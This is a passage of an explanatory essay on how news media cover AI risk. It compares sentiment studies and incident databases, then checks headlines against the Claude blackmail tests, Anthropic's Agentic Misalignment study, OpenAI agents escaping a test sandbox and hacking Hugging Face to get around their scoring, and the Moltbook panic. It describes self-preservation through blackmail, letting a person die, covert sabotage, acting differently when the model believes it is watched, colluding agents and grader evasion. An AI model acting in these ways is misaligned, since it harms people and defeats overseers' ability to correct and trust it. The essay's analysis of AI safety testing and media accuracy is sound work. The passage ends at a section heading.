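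The dangers covered varied between countries. The six-country study, which uses slightly different categories, found social, economic and environmental harms in 45 per cent of the South African articles that reported a negative effect and 25 per cent of the Israeli ones. Malicious use, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, was most common in Australian coverage (39 per cent) and least common in US coverage (31 per cent).

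Coverage also varied with politics. American outlets on the right wrote about malicious use in 43 per cent of such articles, compared with 36 per cent on the left, and about discrimination and toxic content in 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the left. But the two sides often meant different things by these risks. Outlets on the right reported that governments might make AI "woke" and that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while outlets on the left reported on far-right propaganda and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Outlets that gave a risk equal space could therefore still make their readers angry at different people. The percentages for the right come from only about 460 articles, so they are less certain than those for the centre-left, which supplied more than half the American sample.

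Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. When American outlets covered failures of AI systems, those on the left tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards, while those on the right tended to describe a loss of control over civilisation. Outlets at both political extremes covered nearly every kind of risk more than centrist outlets did. This would make sense if hostility towards another group attracts clicks, as the Upworthy tests suggest. However, Allaham and colleagues did not study audiences, and political outlets may instead attract writers who worry more.

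### More incidents, but a smaller share of the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically tracks news reports of harm from AI. It groups articles about the same event into one entry and had about 18,900 entries in November 2026. According to the monitor's page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The apparent rise in the number of bad-news stories can make coverage feel more alarming, as with the Rutgers headlines, even though other AI news grew faster.

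Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, and that a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More people use AI each year, so the number of failures can rise even if each system becomes safer, and these figures therefore don't measure how dangerous AI has become. The OECD also counts "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. One entry from November is a warning by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Another, from December, is a set of warnings that advanced AI might cause a global collapse in asset prices. If outlets report more predictions of this kind, the count rises without anyone being harmed.

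The entries also differ greatly in seriousness. The monitor's software labelled it an incident when Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. It gave the same label to a fraud in Turkey in which people sent large sums to criminals who had used AI to imitate their friends' messages.

The mix of reported harms has also changed. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gained attention relative to the rest, some lost it, and some came and went. TIME reports that stories about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination declined in 2025, while stories about people harmed by interacting with chatbots increased. Reports of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022.

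Journalists' interests influence all these numbers. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its records because they are prominent in the press, and that reporting in languages other than English greatly affects what it finds. Such collections are good evidence of what the news covers, but nobody has an independent count of the harms to compare them with, so they can't reliably show whether the news covers AI in proportion to the danger.

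### Software and human readers

Studies disagree partly because of the tools they use. The simplest sentiment software counts words from a dictionary, as Robertson and colleagues did with Upworthy's headlines. The Rutgers preprint shows how this can fail with an invented headline in which Meta's leaders are "happy" because one version of their model "gladly" outperforms another. Software would probably rate it positive, though it means nothing to the public. Counting words can also misclassify "AI spots deadly cancer earlier" as bad news.

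The preprint ran four such tools on the same headlines. Two rated them mildly positive on average and one very slightly negative. The fourth, which had to label every headline either positive or negative, labelled 60 per cent positive and 40 per cent negative. Someone could quote that 40 per cent to show that coverage was hostile, or either of the mildly positive averages to show the opposite. Neither figure measures fear, since a headline about a disappointing product is also negative.

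Software built to detect fear-mongering can overstate how common it is. The Rutgers team tested one such model on a set in which half the headlines were fear-inducing, and it was right 66 per cent of the time. It caught 58 per cent of the fearful headlines and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the others. Harmless headlines make up a much larger share of real coverage. Among 1,000 typical headlines, 107 would be fear-inducing, and the model would flag about 62 of those plus 231 harmless ones. A researcher who relied on it would report that 29 per cent of headlines spread fear, nearly three times the share that human readers found.

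Software can also undercount negative headlines. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) used a dictionary tool on four months of headlines and counted 3,427 positive and 1,503 negative. A person who labelled headlines for comparison found nearly twice as many negatives.

Modern language models handle context better, but their results depend on the instructions and the choice of model. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini rated more science news as positive when the researchers left "positive" undefined than when they defined the categories. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) recorded the emotions in several models' responses to headlines. For false headlines, the net score for fear was about −70 per cent for the model whose responses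 expressed the most fear and −25 per cent for the one whose responses expressed the least. A study of coverage that used only one of these models might therefore have reached a different conclusion with another.

Human readers are slower and have to agree on definitions. Vicsek's coders mostly agreed, with agreement scores generally above 0.80 out of 1. But agreement shows only that people apply a rule consistently, and they could do that with a bad rule, such as counting every mention of "AI safety" as alarming.

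### Headlines, paywalls and dates

Headlines tend to be more dramatic than their articles. Earlier research cited in the Rutgers preprint found that articles often temper or contradict their headlines, and that writers who quoted a prominent figure on AI's threat to humanity almost always went on to refute the claim. An analysis of headlines will therefore find more alarm than an analysis of full texts. Because most people don't click through to the article, the headline analysis comes closer to what they experience.

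The samples also come from different parts of the press. Vicsek and colleagues chose three prestigious newspapers, all of which charge for access. Allaham and colleagues could download only 18 per cent of the articles they wanted in the six-country study and 26 per cent in the larger one, largely because of paywalls and sign-up pages, so their samples probably contain few articles from such papers. The Rutgers collection mixes newspapers with trade sites, company blogs and press releases, and its largest single source was AI Times, a South Korean specialist outlet. None of these studies examines popular tabloids separately, though one might expect the most lurid headlines there.

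The period a study covers matters because ChatGPT's release changed both the amount of coverage and its subjects. Some research cited by Vicsek and colleagues suggests that outlets have emphasised concerns and risks more since the release, while one preprint argues that positive coverage still dominates. Settling the question would require applying the same method to the same outlets before and after the release, which few studies do.

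### Coverage in 2026, and on video and social media

Few studies have analysed the news of 2026 in this way. *Riding AI to Utopia or Dystopia?* (2026), a preprint from May, used software to study headlines about education, healthcare, robotics and careers, and concluded that the media present AI as a source of both benefits and existential dangers. That fits the older studies, but it describes a range of themes and gives little indication of how common alarm is. The OECD's monitor is up to date, but it tracks subjects, not tone. Of the samples described above, those with known dates all end by late 2024, long before the media storm (a surge of coverage across many outlets) of September 2026.

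There is even less evidence on social media and video. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), one of the few studies to include social media, draws on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with 57 AI professionals. It identifies three recurring debates, about how developers create AI, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. The study describes the arguments people make, but it doesn't show how many posts were alarming or how many people saw them.

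None of these studies examined YouTube thumbnails, short videos or podcasts, even though more people now get news from social media and video networks than from publishers' own sites. Critics who accuse video creators of scaring people about AI may be right, but they rely on memorable examples. A fair test would need a random sample of videos weighted by views, because one video with ten million viewers matters more than a thousand with almost none. The newspaper studies didn't weight headlines by readership either. If the alarming tenth of headlines got half the attention, readers would see much more alarming coverage than the studies' counts imply.

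### Whether the negative stories were accurate

All these measures capture a story's tone or topic but not its accuracy. A report of a wrongful arrest counts as negative whether the reporter verified the case or invented it, and a glowing account of a medical chatbot counts as positive even if the chatbot endangers patients.

The Rutgers preprint calls the level of fearful language "unreasonable", but the study's headline reviewers judged only whether a headline might worry people. The preprint leaves separating justified fears from exaggerated ones to future research. Its verdict seems to depend on a premise in the introduction, that "AI is no more dangerous than a math or statistics textbook" and that only its misuse causes harm. Anyone who accepts this premise will find most warnings about AI itself excessive, while someone who thinks AI could escape human control might think too few headlines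 express fear, since nine in ten are calm.

Negative coverage can reassure readers who fear that machines are about to surpass people. In 2021 the *New York Times* described IBM's Watson, once promoted as a revolution in medicine, as an example of the pitfalls of hype. Stories like that count as negative in Vicsek's study.

Accurate coverage also changes with events. According to the OECD monitor, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, and the government later announced a safety regulator. The AI Incident Database reports a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents. Accurate coverage of 2026 should probably worry readers more than accurate coverage of 2021 did, so darker headlines alone wouldn't show that outlets had become more sensational.

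To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare each story with the evidence behind it, as others did for British universities' press releases about health. No published study appears to have done this for a large sample of stories about AI risk. The comparison would be slow, because someone would have to read the technical report as well as the article, and impossible for stories that rely on anonymous sources or unpublished tests.

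## What gets lost between a safety test and its headline?

One famous story shows what checking AI coverage against the evidence can reveal. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a 120-page report on the model's safety tests. By the next day, news outlets were reporting that Claude had threatened to expose an engineer's affair, but the engineer was a fictional character in one of those tests.

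### The test

According to Anthropic's system card, testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

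The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different.

Given the choice, Claude strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

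Anthropic wrote that extreme actions of this kind were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and that they didn't seem to reflect its ordinary behavior. The model also nearly always described openly what it was doing. After reviewing real trial use as well as staged scenarios, Anthropic's staff concluded that their concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

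The 84 per cent is how often the model resorted to blackmail once testers had put it in that situation, so the behaviour can still be "rare" overall. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI office assistant in a million discovers both that it is about to be replaced and a secret about the person responsible, with nobody else to turn to. If 84 per cent of those assistants resort to blackmail, fewer than one in a million of all assistants will do so. The test was not designed to measure the real figure, which nobody knows and which will probably rise as companies give AI more access to their email.

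The system card also gave better grounds for alarm. Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired, tested an early version of the model and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model the group had studied. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it says it later corrected. Anthropic believed the released version behaved roughly like other models already in use, but it based this on its own similar tests because it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

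### What the headlines kept

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was one of the more accurate headlines. "Ability" is the right word because the test showed what the model could do, not what it usually does. But the headline didn't indicate that there had been a test.

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included the condition that triggered the blackmail, but its present tense made one scenario sound like a general rule. The article's more careful first sentence mentioned testing and used the word "sometimes".

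A careful article can also appear under a misleading headline. In *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, Nolan (2025) told Fortune's readers that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and that the model had only two real options. Someone who saw only the headline would reasonably conclude that the model had threatened to expose a real engineer's affair. Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, went further by presenting Claude's creators as the targets, although the model threatened no one on Anthropic's staff.

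Including a number didn't help much. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate as 84 per cent "of rollouts", but few readers would know that this means test runs. The headline also included Apollo's finding about deception but left out that it concerned an early version of the model.

IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* needed only three words to mention the test. Green Matters' *Routine Testing Reveals AI Will Resort to Blackmail When Threatened by Users*, which retold the BBC's story, also mentioned testing but misinformed its readers. The scenario was not routine, and the headline replaced the fictional engineer with "users", a group that includes anyone with a chatbot.

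None of these headlines mentioned that the testers had closed off the alternatives. They could have mentioned the test itself without running longer. "AI model threatened to expose an affair in a staged test" has 11 words, three fewer than Fortune's headline.

A year later, in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, Siddell (2026) reported for GB News on Anthropic's explanation that the model had learned the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil. The article's first sentence still referred to the model's "human user", although the engineer was invented.

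### What a 96 per cent blackmail rate measures

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a fictional company's email. The main version gave the model two reasons to act. The researchers told it to serve American interests, then let it discover that a new executive was taking the company in a different direction. It also discovered that the executive, who was having an affair, planned to replace it that same day with a system that shared the executive's goals.

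In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement, some of the rates changed a great deal.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and replacement | With replacement only |
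|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 went from 80 per cent to none. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement as well, no model blackmailed anyone, although the compromising emails were still there. A rate that depends so heavily on the details of a scenario cannot be a general property of the model, in the way that a car's top speed is a property of the car. (No blackmail in 100 runs doesn't prove that a model would never do it. A true rate of up to about 3 per cent could easily produce that result, and a far lower rate would matter in a product with millions of users.)

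The researchers also repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any likely successor would make the same decision. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so many important facts close together may have encouraged the models to use them.

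The result still can't be dismissed as merely an artefact of testing, and artificial tests may even understate the problem. In a further experiment with 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before acting. It used blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that it was in an evaluation, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it concluded that the situation was real. Anthropic was cautious about this finding as well, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its behaviour.

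The most extreme scenario trapped the executive in a server room without enough oxygen and let the model cancel the emergency call. Most of the models reported for this scenario cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and used it to find out whether there was anything the models would refuse to do. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, an article by the law scholar Salib (2025) on the legal site Lawfare, discussed the research. The headline presents the reader as the person who might die, and the word "simulations" appears in the summary below it.

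### The case against the tests

Critics of the blackmail story blame the researchers as well as the reporters. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science and technology advisers, made that case on television in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" and had left blackmail as the only logical response. He argued that the model was following instructions, not scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour outside a test.

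Much of this is right. Anthropic itself reported that it had revised the prompts to produce bad behaviour and knew of no cases in real use. But none of the prompts instructed a model to blackmail anyone, and the models could always have accepted being replaced. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 per cent to 37 per cent. It still disobeyed in more than a third of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was merely following instructions.

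In the same Fox Business article, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, exaggerated in the opposite direction by claiming that every model had burrowed into systems it had no permission to enter. But in the blackmail scenario, the fictional company had given the model full access to its emails.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers that includes Milton Mueller, argues that safety researchers design experiments to find machine autonomy and have a strong incentive to find it. Evidence of danger brings funding and front-page coverage, while nobody would put "advanced AI models are just scaled-up computing infrastructures" on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. The group also suspects that some of the coverage is a developer's publicity. Once the instructions behind an experiment become public, it argues, the model no longer appears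 autonomous.

The incentive is real, and nobody knows how many uneventful tests have gone unpublished. The claim about instructions is weaker in this case. Anthropic published its methods, its code and the control runs in which nothing happened, and the behaviour still needs explaining.

Blanket suspicion can also lead to mistakes. After a *Wall Street Journal* story about an AI agent that "bullied" a Denver engineer who had rejected its code, the Internet Governance Project asked whether the incident was a simulation and whether the engineer had been part of the experiment. The incident was real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent published a personal attack on the engineer, a volunteer who maintained a widely used software library, to pressure him into changing his mind. This was attempted coercion of a real person, though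 it doesn't contradict Sacks because it wasn't blackmail over a shutdown.

Other critics focus on what gets left out when people retell the results. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a London talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and told the audience that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine objects that retellings of that test omit the goal humans had given the model. The omission matters because a model that resists shutdown to finish an assigned task needs different instructions, while one that resists for its own sake would be a much stranger and harder problem.

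Some researchers answer that the critics have mistaken the purpose of the tests. Anthropic was only trying to show that a behaviour is possible, and one clear example is enough for that, however long it took to find. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* describes such experiments as a way to map which situations lead to which actions, and argues that the results can be useful even if the prompt is unlikely or took hundreds of attempts to write. Developers had trained these models to avoid harmful behaviour, so they learn something from a scenario in which the training fails, even if it would never occur in a real office.

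The blogger nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes this verdict and responds that nostalgebraist raised good points but demanded more rigour than people ask of other research.

Both sides could agree that a result showing something can happen doesn't support a headline about how often it happens. Someone could easily make that mistake again with Lynch and colleagues' newer tests. In one simulated project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and then secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. A headline writer could turn that into "Google's AI sabotages its makers 55 per cent of the time", but with only 20 runs, the true rate in that exact scenario could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

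Ranking the models would be just as risky. Ten of the other 11 models never covertly sabotaged the project, but Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. They also report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 figures no longer describe its current models.

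### Where the exaggeration enters

Research on health news suggests checking the source before blaming reporters. A 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined British universities' press releases. When a release wrongly implied that a result from animal experiments applied to people, 86 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it didn't. Applying animal results to people is much like applying the results of a staged AI test to everyday use. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

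That finding was observational, but Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They assigned some releases wording that matched the strength of the evidence, some an explicit caution about cause and effect, and some both. They found no sign that accurate headlines and claims, or caveats, reduced the chance of coverage. Press officers often used cautious wording in releases that were not supposed to have it, which weakened the comparison. Still, the trial gives little support to the excuse that caution keeps research out of the news.

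The blackmail story of May 2025 doesn't fit the health pattern well, because most of the context was lost in the headline. Anthropic described the two-option scenario in the same short passage as the 84 per cent figure, and reporters repeated at least part of the set-up in their articles.

In June some of the distortion began with Anthropic, which chose to open its study with its most striking results, a chart of five models that all had blackmail rates of 79 per cent or more. The full chart, much further down, includes four models at 15 per cent or less. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, kept Anthropic's main caveats but wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 per cent, when seven of the 16 models had lower rates. Nolan's figures match a passage in which Anthropic lists five models, but a reporter should have read the next sentence, where Anthropic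 reports that Llama 4 Maverick had not resorted to blackmail at all.

The language of intention also came from Anthropic, which wrote that the models had not stumbled into bad behaviour but "calculated it as the optimal path". Nolan quoted this. The models' written reasoning does contain such calculations, but a reader who doesn't know that the researchers prompted the models to deliberate and removed the better options will imagine the models scheming more independently than they did.

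Companies may also suffer for publishing bad results at all, a possibility that Adams and colleagues' trial didn't address. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, observed that Anthropic faced a backlash on social media for disclosing a test in which Claude reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Goldman, then an AI reporter at Fortune, worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both cases predate the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. But the concern is reasonable, because if alarming headlines are mainly about companies that publish their tests, a company that tests less will look safer. Goldman wanted more disclosure with enough context to understand it, and admitted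 that nobody had yet worked out how to provide both.

### A real break-in

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. The headlines looked much like those of the previous year, with a machine as the subject and a misdeed in the past tense. Readers could not tell from the grammar that the earlier story involved a fictional engineer and this one a real company.

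OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July in an announcement headlined "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). Every word may be defensible, but the company's headline gave readers false reassurance by leaving out the most important fact, that OpenAI's own models had caused the incident.

News outlets were more informative. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". A year earlier, a sentence like that would probably have described a simulation, but this time both the hacking and the cheating turned out to be real. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, by the programmer Willison (2026), attributed the attack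 to the company in its title, which made it clearer who was responsible for the agents.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. It describes what investigators from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. A reporter could accurately have called this a coordinated hack by hundreds of AI agents, alarming as that sounds.

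Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) was similarly accurate. OpenAI's researchers had described that earlier breach at the start of August.

Many early accounts got the motive wrong. Willison wrote that the model had broken in to steal the answers to its test, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the same motive, citing OpenAI. According to METR, the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Within hours of first making contact, they had found a way to produce the answers themselves, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had done it and were looking for a way around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never had such a check.

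Fortune's phrase "to cheat on an evaluation" was broadly right because it covered either motive, but the more specific claim about stolen answers was wrong. The reporters who made that claim were repeating what OpenAI had told them while its own understanding was still changing, so checking their stories against the company's announcement would not have revealed the error.

The agents' actual motive is arguably more worrying than the one first reported. Developers can deal with stolen answers by guarding them better, but agents that work together to deceive the system grading them threaten the method developers use to find out whether their models are safe. The early story about answer theft described the wrong kind of risk and probably understated the danger.

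After METR's report, iTnews ran the headline *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, which came much closer to the findings. "To hide benchmark cheating" fairly summarizes what METR found. "Paranoid" is more doubtful because it suggests a disturbed mind, while METR found a mistaken belief about the scoring.

METR's account has limits too. The records were so extensive that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR also acknowledged considering how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A headline that presents the motive as settled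 would therefore claim slightly more than METR does.

The investigation also found an accidental version of the feature that critics considered most artificial in the blackmail test, whose designers had deliberately left the model no acceptable way to succeed. A year later, in a test with a real victim, many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could complete, which the people who built the test hadn't realised. The agents could still have stopped and reported failure, just as Claude could have accepted its replacement. The blackmail test didn't predict the break-in, and its percentages don't measure how often such things happen.

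## Why do stories of AI systems plotting in secret keep spreading?

OpenAI's agents did contact one another without permission and work together in an attack. By then, news outlets had told much the same story at least three times, about Facebook chatbots in 2017, an American military drone in 2023 and a social network for AI agents in early 2026. Each time, the central claim turned out to be false or exaggerated when somebody checked it.

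### The secret language and the killer drone

In 2017 researchers at Facebook (now Meta) and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to haggle with each other over books, hats and balls. Nothing in the training rewarded the bots for using English, so they drifted into a shorthand. "I i can i i i everything else" meant roughly that one bot would take three items and the other could have the rest. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes the *Telegraph*'s version: "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many reports suggested that the company had shut the bots down out of fear.

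The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they adjusted the experiment and carried on. The claim about language was more or less true, and the behavior was not unusual, since other teams have seen agents develop their own codes when training rewards cooperation. Reporters invented the motives, claiming that the bots wanted secrecy and that the company was frightened.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly within days, and several outlets explained what had really happened. But the story kept spreading, and Kahn was still correcting it nine years later.

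The drone story came from an official who seemed well placed to know. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval to fire. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

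The society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread worldwide at the start of June. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. By 2 June, about a day after the story began to spread, Hamilton himself had told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone was a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Some outlets rewrote their headlines.

Reporters who quoted the society's summary accurately still published a false story. The scenario illustrated a problem that AI researchers take seriously, in which a system rewarded for one result treats human control as an obstacle. But it was a thought experiment, so it showed only what its author expected to happen.

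### Moltbook's first week

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents could post and people could only read. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. Within days, agents appeared to be declaring themselves conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and proposing a language that humans couldn't understand. One manifesto called for a "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence.

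The *New York Post* ran the headline "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", quoted in Brown (2026), *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*. Small (2026), *'We Are the New Gods'*, in *Entrepreneur*, said that 1.5 million agents were communicating on Moltbook without humans monitoring them, although anyone could read the site.

The first corrections came quickly. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Stewart traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Both Brown and Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reported this on 2 February, five days after the launch.

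Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces where humans could not watch. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the same magazine's view that even posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the agents and told them how to behave.

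*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, found that anyone could post as an agent by sending a simple request to the site, which had no way of checking whether an AI had written a post. The site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. That average may be misleading, because a Wiz researcher said he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total included them, everyone else had about 30 each on average.

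### How much did people write?

Wiz showed that people could have written the posts, but did not show how many they wrote. Li (2026) tried to estimate this in *The Moltbook Illusion* from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. An owner who keeps stepping in will make those intervals irregular. To measure irregularity, Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of one, one, one and 21 hours scores well above 1.

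Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral themes, including consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans, to the first agent that posted about each, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous.

This is suggestive, but timing can't show who chose the words, because an owner can write a manifesto into an agent's instructions and let it post on schedule. Li also had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and relied mainly on what happened after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports, contradictorily, that the human-influenced agents returned first, making up 88 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, and that autonomous agents resumed posting before the human operators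 did.

Hostile posts fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards, and Li infers that people had been keeping them going. But the phrase "my human", whose popularity Li attributes to the site's posting instructions, also became much rarer, so a fall doesn't necessarily point to human authors. Some of the novelty may have worn off.

Other researchers disagree about how spontaneous the activity was. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe agents as spontaneously developing governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. *When Agents Talk* (2026) emphasises that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and topics, though some owners leave it more freedom than others. *Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for ideas that spread from agent to agent by themselves and found several attempts, but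 concluded that probably none had succeeded. A single agent wrote most of the posts about Crustafarianism.

There is good evidence that people wrote or arranged some of the most widely shared posts. It is plausible, but less well supported, that they wrote or arranged nearly all the strange material.

The hostile posts were also rare. Zhang and colleagues found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. On its busiest early day the site received nearly 43,000 posts. At the 0.43 per cent rate Li found, about 185 of those would have been hostile, enough for anyone looking for one to screenshot.

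### Headlines that disagreed with their articles

Several outlets knew the story was doubtful and still put the plot in the headline. Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*, published on Futurism, reported that the hype was overblown, that people could take over any agent and that some popular screenshots were fake. Davidson (2026), *AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction'*, appeared on the car and technology site Supercar Blondie on 5 February and said in its opening lines that the reality was "far less apocalyptic than it sounds".

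Fortune is the most instructive case because it ran an alarming headline after it had already published the corrections. Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's findings on 2 February, and the next day Kahn, its AI editor, compared the excitement to the false alarm of 2017. On 6 February, Fortune ran an Associated Press story, Huamani (2026), *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. The rest of the headline described the agents as starting a religion and plotting "to overthrow humans", while a heading inside the article read "Skynet is not here, experts say", referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

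Critics of misleading headlines can also leave out context. Kahn complained that a "normally sober science website" had announced that a social network for AI "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity". Those words match the first half of Live Science's headline, which continues "but some experts say it's a hoax". Unless Live Science added the second half later, Kahn left out the qualification in an article about misleading coverage.

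The corrections to the Moltbook story came early and reached large outlets. Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw them, but editors still used the original claim. A reader who saw only the headlines on 6 February could easily have missed four days of debunking.

### The danger behind the spectacle

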